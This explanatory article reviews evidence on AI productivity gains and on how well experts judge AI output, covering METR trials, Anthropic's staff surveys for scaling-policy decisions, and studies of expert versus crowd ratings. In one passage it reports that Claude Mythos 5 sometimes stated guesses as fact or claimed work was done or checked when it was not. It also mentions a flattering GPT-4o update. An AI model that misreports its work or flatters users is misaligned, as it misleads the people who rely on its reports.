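METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results but warned that they are unreliable.

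| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, but METR's main concern is that the trial was missing some developers and tasks. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

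A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer submits only those six to the trial, it will find no saving. METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate how much AI helped.

Measuring time had also become harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it difficult to say how long any one task had taken. The first trial had depended on developers being able to say how long each task took.

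METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, partly because of conversations with participants, although its own first trial gave good reason to doubt such reports. Some developers' refusal to work without AI is somewhat better evidence, because they gave up paid work. But they may have refused because working without AI had become unpleasant, rather than because it was slow. One developer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Walking is both slower and more tiring, so the comparison fits either explanation.

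### Three times the speed, up to twice the value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

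Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but has added little value if the project hardly needed a chart. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code were small fixes of a kind that people say they would usually put off.

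METR doubts that the answers are accurate. Two questions about value were supposed to be roughly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though that knowledge could have made them too cautious. The sample is also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

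The median survey respondent, looking back to March 2025, said that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The developers in the trial were slower with AI at about that time. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups did different work and the survey asked about value rather than speed. But it would be risky to assume that the survey's respondents judged their gains any better than the developers did.

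METR wrote in its survey report that it knew of only one study comparing reported and measured gains in the same quantity for the same people, which was its own trial with 16 developers. The available evidence therefore can't show how large the gap between felt and measured speed is with current tools. For example, if developers believe AI makes them three times as fast when it makes them 1.5 times as fast, they would be right that it helps but would overestimate how much.

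A new comparison would need developers willing to do some work without AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to take part.

Records of what programmers produce avoid the imagined comparison. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But more code doesn't have to mean more progress. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they took longer to finish than without it.

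*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. So a programmer can be right about finishing sooner while colleagues lose time checking the code. These data don't come from an experiment, so other changes at the companies may explain part of the pattern.

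### When staff impressions decide on safeguards

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to stronger safeguards when its models reach certain levels of capability. In early 2026, one such level was the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk would no longer keep up.

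The company had relied on automated research tasks to show that its models were below this threshold. A model that fails these tasks can't do a researcher's job, but one that passes may not be able to either, because the tasks are short and well defined. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the testing report that accompanies a new model) that the model had "saturated" most of these tasks. On one of them, the model, with an experimental setup, made a piece of code run 427 times faster. A speedup of 300 times represented about 40 hours of expert work.

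Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Its earlier staff survey about Claude Opus 4.5 covered fewer than 20 people, according to METR. This time Anthropic included people in general research and maintenance roles as well as heavy users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. The main question was whether the model had a more than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and supporting software.

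Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers inconsistent with these, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none of 16.

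The same people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They described it as powerful enough for much of the work but poor at revising its plans and at finding simple solutions. Anthropic called its case that the model was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

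In this decision, staff impressions outweighed the benchmark results. The model had passed most of the tests, but people who used it concluded that passing them did not mean it could do the job.

### Reviewers' objections

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic could release the model under its existing safeguards but thought the company's system for deciding this had broken down. He wrote, "We're relying on vibes", though he considered every other company's system worse.

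METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest-probability answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who saw a 40% chance of replacement would have chosen the same answer as one who saw almost no chance, yet 40% would be alarming for a threshold of this kind. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

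The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input to the decision on safeguards, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk. If any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in a way that understated the risk, nobody would have found out. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that staff had come under strong pressure. However, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so "none of 16" was not quite accurate.

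The sample is also small. If 17% of all technical staff believed the model could replace a junior researcher, there would be about a 5% chance that a random group of 16 included none of them.

METR was sceptical partly because people in its 2025 trial had badly overestimated how much AI helped their work. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their answers would make the model seem closer to the threshold than it was, which is the safer mistake. The wording and the one-sided follow-up could have made it seem further away, and nobody knows which influence was stronger.

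METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but removed nothing from it.)

Anthropic defends the survey by arguing that automated tests no longer help and that measuring real effects on its research could eventually be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. This is a good reason to ask staff, but it doesn't justify asking only 16 people or giving them such coarse answer options. METR's proposed changes would take very little work compared with building harder tests.

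### The fourfold productivity estimate

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it could already replace a junior researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it might after three months' work on tools | 3 (likely) | 4 (50% chance) |
| Follow-up | All five of these people | None |

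Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would again lower the numbers, but it held none. In the initial responses, the share who saw replacement as at least an even chance was about the same for both models (five of 16 and five of 18), even though the newer model was clearly stronger on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks. The newer model may not have improved at the long, ambiguous projects that staff cared about, or the survey may have been too small to detect the improvement.

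Anthropic's main basis for the decision was its daily experience of using the model, not this survey. The executive responsible for the policy made the final judgement, which was qualitative. The company admitted that the grounds for this judgement were hard to explain to outsiders.

Separately, Anthropic asked staff how much more productive the model made them than having no AI. METR describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was about four times. Anthropic argued that the overall pace of AI progress had still not doubled, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times as large to double the pace.

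Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the figure has no clear meaning. It notes that Anthropic published neither the question it asked nor how long people spent answering. "Four times as productive" could mean that staff would need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI. It could also mean that AI is as useful as making everyone four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings, which would be a far larger benefit.

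The difference matters for forecasts of AI progress. With computing power held constant, Redwood's rough model is:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × (labour speed)^0.55 + 1/3

The last third stands for progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. If people really did everything four times as fast, the pace of progress would be about 1.75 times what it would be without AI, because four to the power 0.55 is about 2.15. Redwood's own guess for labour speed was about 1.55, which by the same formula gives a pace of only about 1.2. In this model, a labour speed of about 5.3 would double the pace, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies that doubling it would take a labour speed of roughly 40.

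Redwood's guess of 1.55 is also an impression, from people outside the company, and Redwood describes it as low-confidence. Redwood doesn't recommend abandoning surveys, but would prefer an outside organisation to survey staff who understand exactly what each kind of speedup means, even if they aren't representative.

Anthropic had some direct evidence that first impressions of the model were too favourable. During the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan rather than discovering something. Anthropic mainly checked positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that people had underrated.

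### From surveys to records of daily use

Anthropic's later system cards still rely on impressions, but they add evidence from the model's work. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses and published examples of failures. In 41 cases the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. Readers can judge the published examples for themselves, unlike a statement that the model does not seem close to replacing a researcher. However, Anthropic used Claude to find the problems and chose which examples to publish.

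In July 2026, Anthropic again said daily use was its most significant reason for concluding that a model, this time Claude Opus 5, was below the threshold. The company also tracks productivity estimates and output measures but publishes little about them for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't check whether staff reports match their actual output.

By September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had built a test called CoBench from its own past problems. The model being tested receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at an earlier date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model marks the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Mythos 5.1 scored below the 85% minimum that Anthropic expects from a model that could fully replace its researchers.

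Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggested that the test might be at fault, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations. It may be right, but it has not published a measurement of how much either model helped its engineers, which would settle the disagreement. In the same system card, METR wrote that it suspected the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview had been too high, though it had not examined how Anthropic arrived at it.

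## Whether experts judge better than crowds

Anthropic relied on its researchers' impressions because they knew the work better than any outsider did. People who defend impressions often reason the same way. They accept that flattery and bold text sway volunteers on a website, but they blame the volunteers' carelessness and would ask experts instead. This defence works only if experts agree with one another reasonably often and their opinions hold up once the results are known.

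### How often experts agree

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared the votes on their arena with experts' verdicts. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, who judged 160 past contests without knowing which model had written which answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per contest. The table shows how often two judges chose the same winner.

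| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most disagreements between experts to questions with no right answer, and most of the crowd's extra disagreements to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

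These percentages are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than both opponents. The experts preferred it in 82.5% to 89.4% of contests. Leaving ties aside, always choosing GPT-4-Turbo would have matched each expert more often than the crowd did. The crowd's votes still put the right model ahead, which is enough for a ranking. But the test provides little evidence about closely matched models, where careless votes could change the order.

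Experts agreed much less about research proposals. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, spending about six minutes on it. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance (68%) only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion.

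Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from such confident judgements, keeping pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal in 77% of its 92 pairs. This estimate takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so a lenient marker might have scored one proposal and a harsh marker the other. In 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and these researchers agreed with the benchmark 83% of the time. Neither figure shows how often experts agree in general, because the benchmark leaves out the many pairs on which the researchers were unsure or saw little difference.

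The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably have prevented many of these disagreements, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that the judges in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But careful reading can't settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to qualities such as novelty and importance.

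### Surge AI's alternative to Arena

Surge AI, which sells expert ratings, reviewed 500 crowd votes from Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. One voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area.

Surge's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. If Surge and the voters always picked a winner, they would have disagreed about half the time by tossing coins, so the figure would mean that voters did no better than chance by Surge's standards. The Berkeley students disagreed with voters in only 17% to 27% of contests. Surge may have reviewed contests between closer models or counted ties differently, but it did not publish how it chose the votes or how often its own reviewers agreed with each other. Its examples show that wrong answers sometimes win, but they don't show how often.

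In 2026, Surge AI launched a rival leaderboard called Antidote. Its raters judge answers in their own fields, using prompts from their past work and lives. They check citations, run code, and can spend hours on one response. Surge aims to find the answer "you'd still be glad you got a month later". The first version covers everyday use, and Surge plans others for fields such as medicine and law.

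Raters often have the advantage of knowing how the original problem turned out. A programmer who has since found a bug, for example, can quickly see which answer identifies it. But raters predict which answer would last, without following each model's advice for a month. Surge's launch announcement includes no test of those predictions and no figures on agreement between raters.

John Schulman suspects that having people rate answers to their own prompts encourages sycophancy. Surge expects its experts to notice flattery, but OpenAI's experienced testers felt only that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off.

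Surge's examples suggest that checking matters at least as much as expertise. In one, specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience opened the citations in an essay about dopamine and found that they led to real papers on unrelated subjects. In another, a rater from upstate New York found that most of the restaurants a model had recommended didn't exist. An ordinary voter with an hour and a reason to check could probably have caught both errors.

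### An appeal to taste

There is no reference answer for which of two jokes is funnier, so judges have to rely on taste. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted answers from GPT-4 and OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 to five humorous prompts and asked people to vote for the better one. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 Reviewed* (2025), GPT-4.5 won only one of the five polls. Karpathy preferred its answer every time and attributed the difference to "high taste". The voters were often divided. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025) gives GPT-4.5's share as 56%, 43% and 35% on the first three prompts.

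Karpathy may have noticed something that most voters missed. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* reported coming to prefer GPT-4.5 after looking more closely at other examples. But attributing GPT-4.5's loss in the poll to voters' poor taste makes the claim that it is better untestable, since a win would have counted as evidence for that claim. Mowshowitz, who thinks GPT-4.5 has excellent taste, warns that "taste" can come to mean only "that which people with taste prefer".

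Another commenter called the talk of taste "an accidental admission of defeat", because people had easily found obvious improvements in earlier models. But Karpathy, in notes quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, recalled that clear examples of GPT-4 beating its predecessor had also been hard to find.

Five prompts are too few to settle the matter. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, human testers preferred the model to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the category. A model that gives the better answer to 57% of prompts will still win at most one of five random prompts about 11% of the time.

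Researchers could test the claim by choosing the people with taste in advance. Comedy writers, for example, could judge a few hundred unlabelled pairs of jokes. If GPT-4.5 was better in ways that only people with taste notice, the writers should prefer its jokes more often than the public does. If they didn't, the model's supporters would have to give up the claim or explain why comedy writers are poor judges of jokes.

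### Research ideas before and after the work

Research ideas allow a stricter test because someone can carry them out. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from language processing researchers, without knowing who had written them. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether those ratings would last after the ideas were carried out.

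Forty-three researchers each received a randomly assigned idea from a topic they had chosen. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
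|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final averages were also lower, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas' lead became significant on everything except novelty. That analysis overstates the strength of the evidence, because several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas.

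The first ratings also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. The true correlations could be much higher, because each group had only about 20 ideas and noise in the reviewers' scores would have weakened the measured correlations.

Many of the first reviewers had assumed that the proposed method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make "a solid paper" if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished work could see that some methods barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

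The researchers who carried out the ideas changed some details, but this explains only a little of the drop. One reviewer had been impressed by an AI idea's plan to have native speakers judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised that choice. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but leaving them out didn't change the main result.

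The later scores are still experts' opinions, though better informed ones. The researchers also spent less time on AI ideas than on human ones (94 hours on average, against 113), although reviewers rated the code equally good. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas current models produce. It is better evidence about the limits of experts' foresight. Because no crowd rated the same ideas, it can't show whether experts did better than other people would have.

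Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so its 77% agreement doesn't establish that the researchers preferred the better ones. Two newer benchmarks compare AI judgement with what happened later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) looks at points where an AI agent could have taken different directions and uses the recorded results to decide which was better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that four research communities went on to publish, and finds that the AI agents fall well short of human taste. But publication also depends on experts' judgement, so an AI could score badly for avoiding a popular but unproductive line of research.

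### Translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers had long used both crowds and experts, and they found that choosing one over the other could reverse a ranking. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) argued that results depend on who the raters are and whether they see whole documents. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then compared several evaluation methods on machine and human translations from a 2020 competition.

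In their most detailed method, professional translators saw the whole document and marked each error, up to five per segment (usually a sentence). A major error added 5 points to the segment's score, most minor ones added 1, and minor punctuation errors added 0.1, so lower scores were better. A segment with one major error and two ordinary minor ones scored 7.

For Chinese to English, the competition's crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked it ahead of every machine. The professionals also ranked the crowd's second-place system eighth.

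Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score each segment from 0 to 6. Readers can use the published rankings to calculate the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the one from marked errors.

| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Competition's official ratings | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 0.90 | 0.32 |
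| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Professionals produced almost the same ranking with or without marking errors, so in this study their expertise mattered more than the detailed procedure. The comparison somewhat favours the professionals, because three of them scored each segment but only one crowd worker did. It also uses the professionals' own error marks as the standard. Most automatic measures of translation quality agreed with those marks better than the official human ratings did, which gives that choice some independent support.

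The rating procedure also mattered. Crowd workers using the 0–6 scale came much closer to the professionals' ranking than the official English-to-German raters did, even though the official raters were researchers and translators. The official ratings covered different documents for different systems and averaged fewer than one rating for every two segments. The crowd workers rated every segment from every system, so no system could gain from getting easier documents.

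Marking errors also separated human translations from machine ones more clearly, and it gave a reason for each score that someone else could check. On individual segments, the professionals' simple scores agreed only moderately with the error marks. Freitag and colleagues consider simple professional scores good enough for a competition, but recommend marking errors when a developer compares two similar versions of one system. They didn't ask crowd workers to mark errors, so the study doesn't show how much of the professionals' advantage crowd workers would have gained with a better procedure.

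### Maintainers and a coding benchmark

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), experts found fault with a benchmark, not a crowd. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, gives AI agents 500 real problems from open-source software projects and tests their code automatically. A project's maintainers apply a stricter standard when they decide whether to merge a change into the official version, because they will have to maintain the code.

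METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and had them review 296 code changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, METR found they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's.

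Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', a difference that a pass/fail test can't detect.

METR's design makes these opinions much more convincing than a typical complaint about a benchmark. The maintainers knew the projects and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change. METR asked them to explain each rejection and paid a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. METR also measured how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these.

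To adjust for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap would have been 35 points instead of 24, because it would have included rejections that human programmers also received. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. If the true figure were 55%, near the low end of the range consistent with a sample that small, the gap would still be about 16 points.

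The review was not entirely realistic. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. The AI models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after criticism. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. Newer models might also do better. The study mainly shows that passing the tests doesn't mean a change is ready to use.

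The benchmark also fails some good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so a different solution can fail. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. Its own check supported this for 26 of 27 problems, but if the assumption fails more often elsewhere, METR's estimate of the gap is too high.
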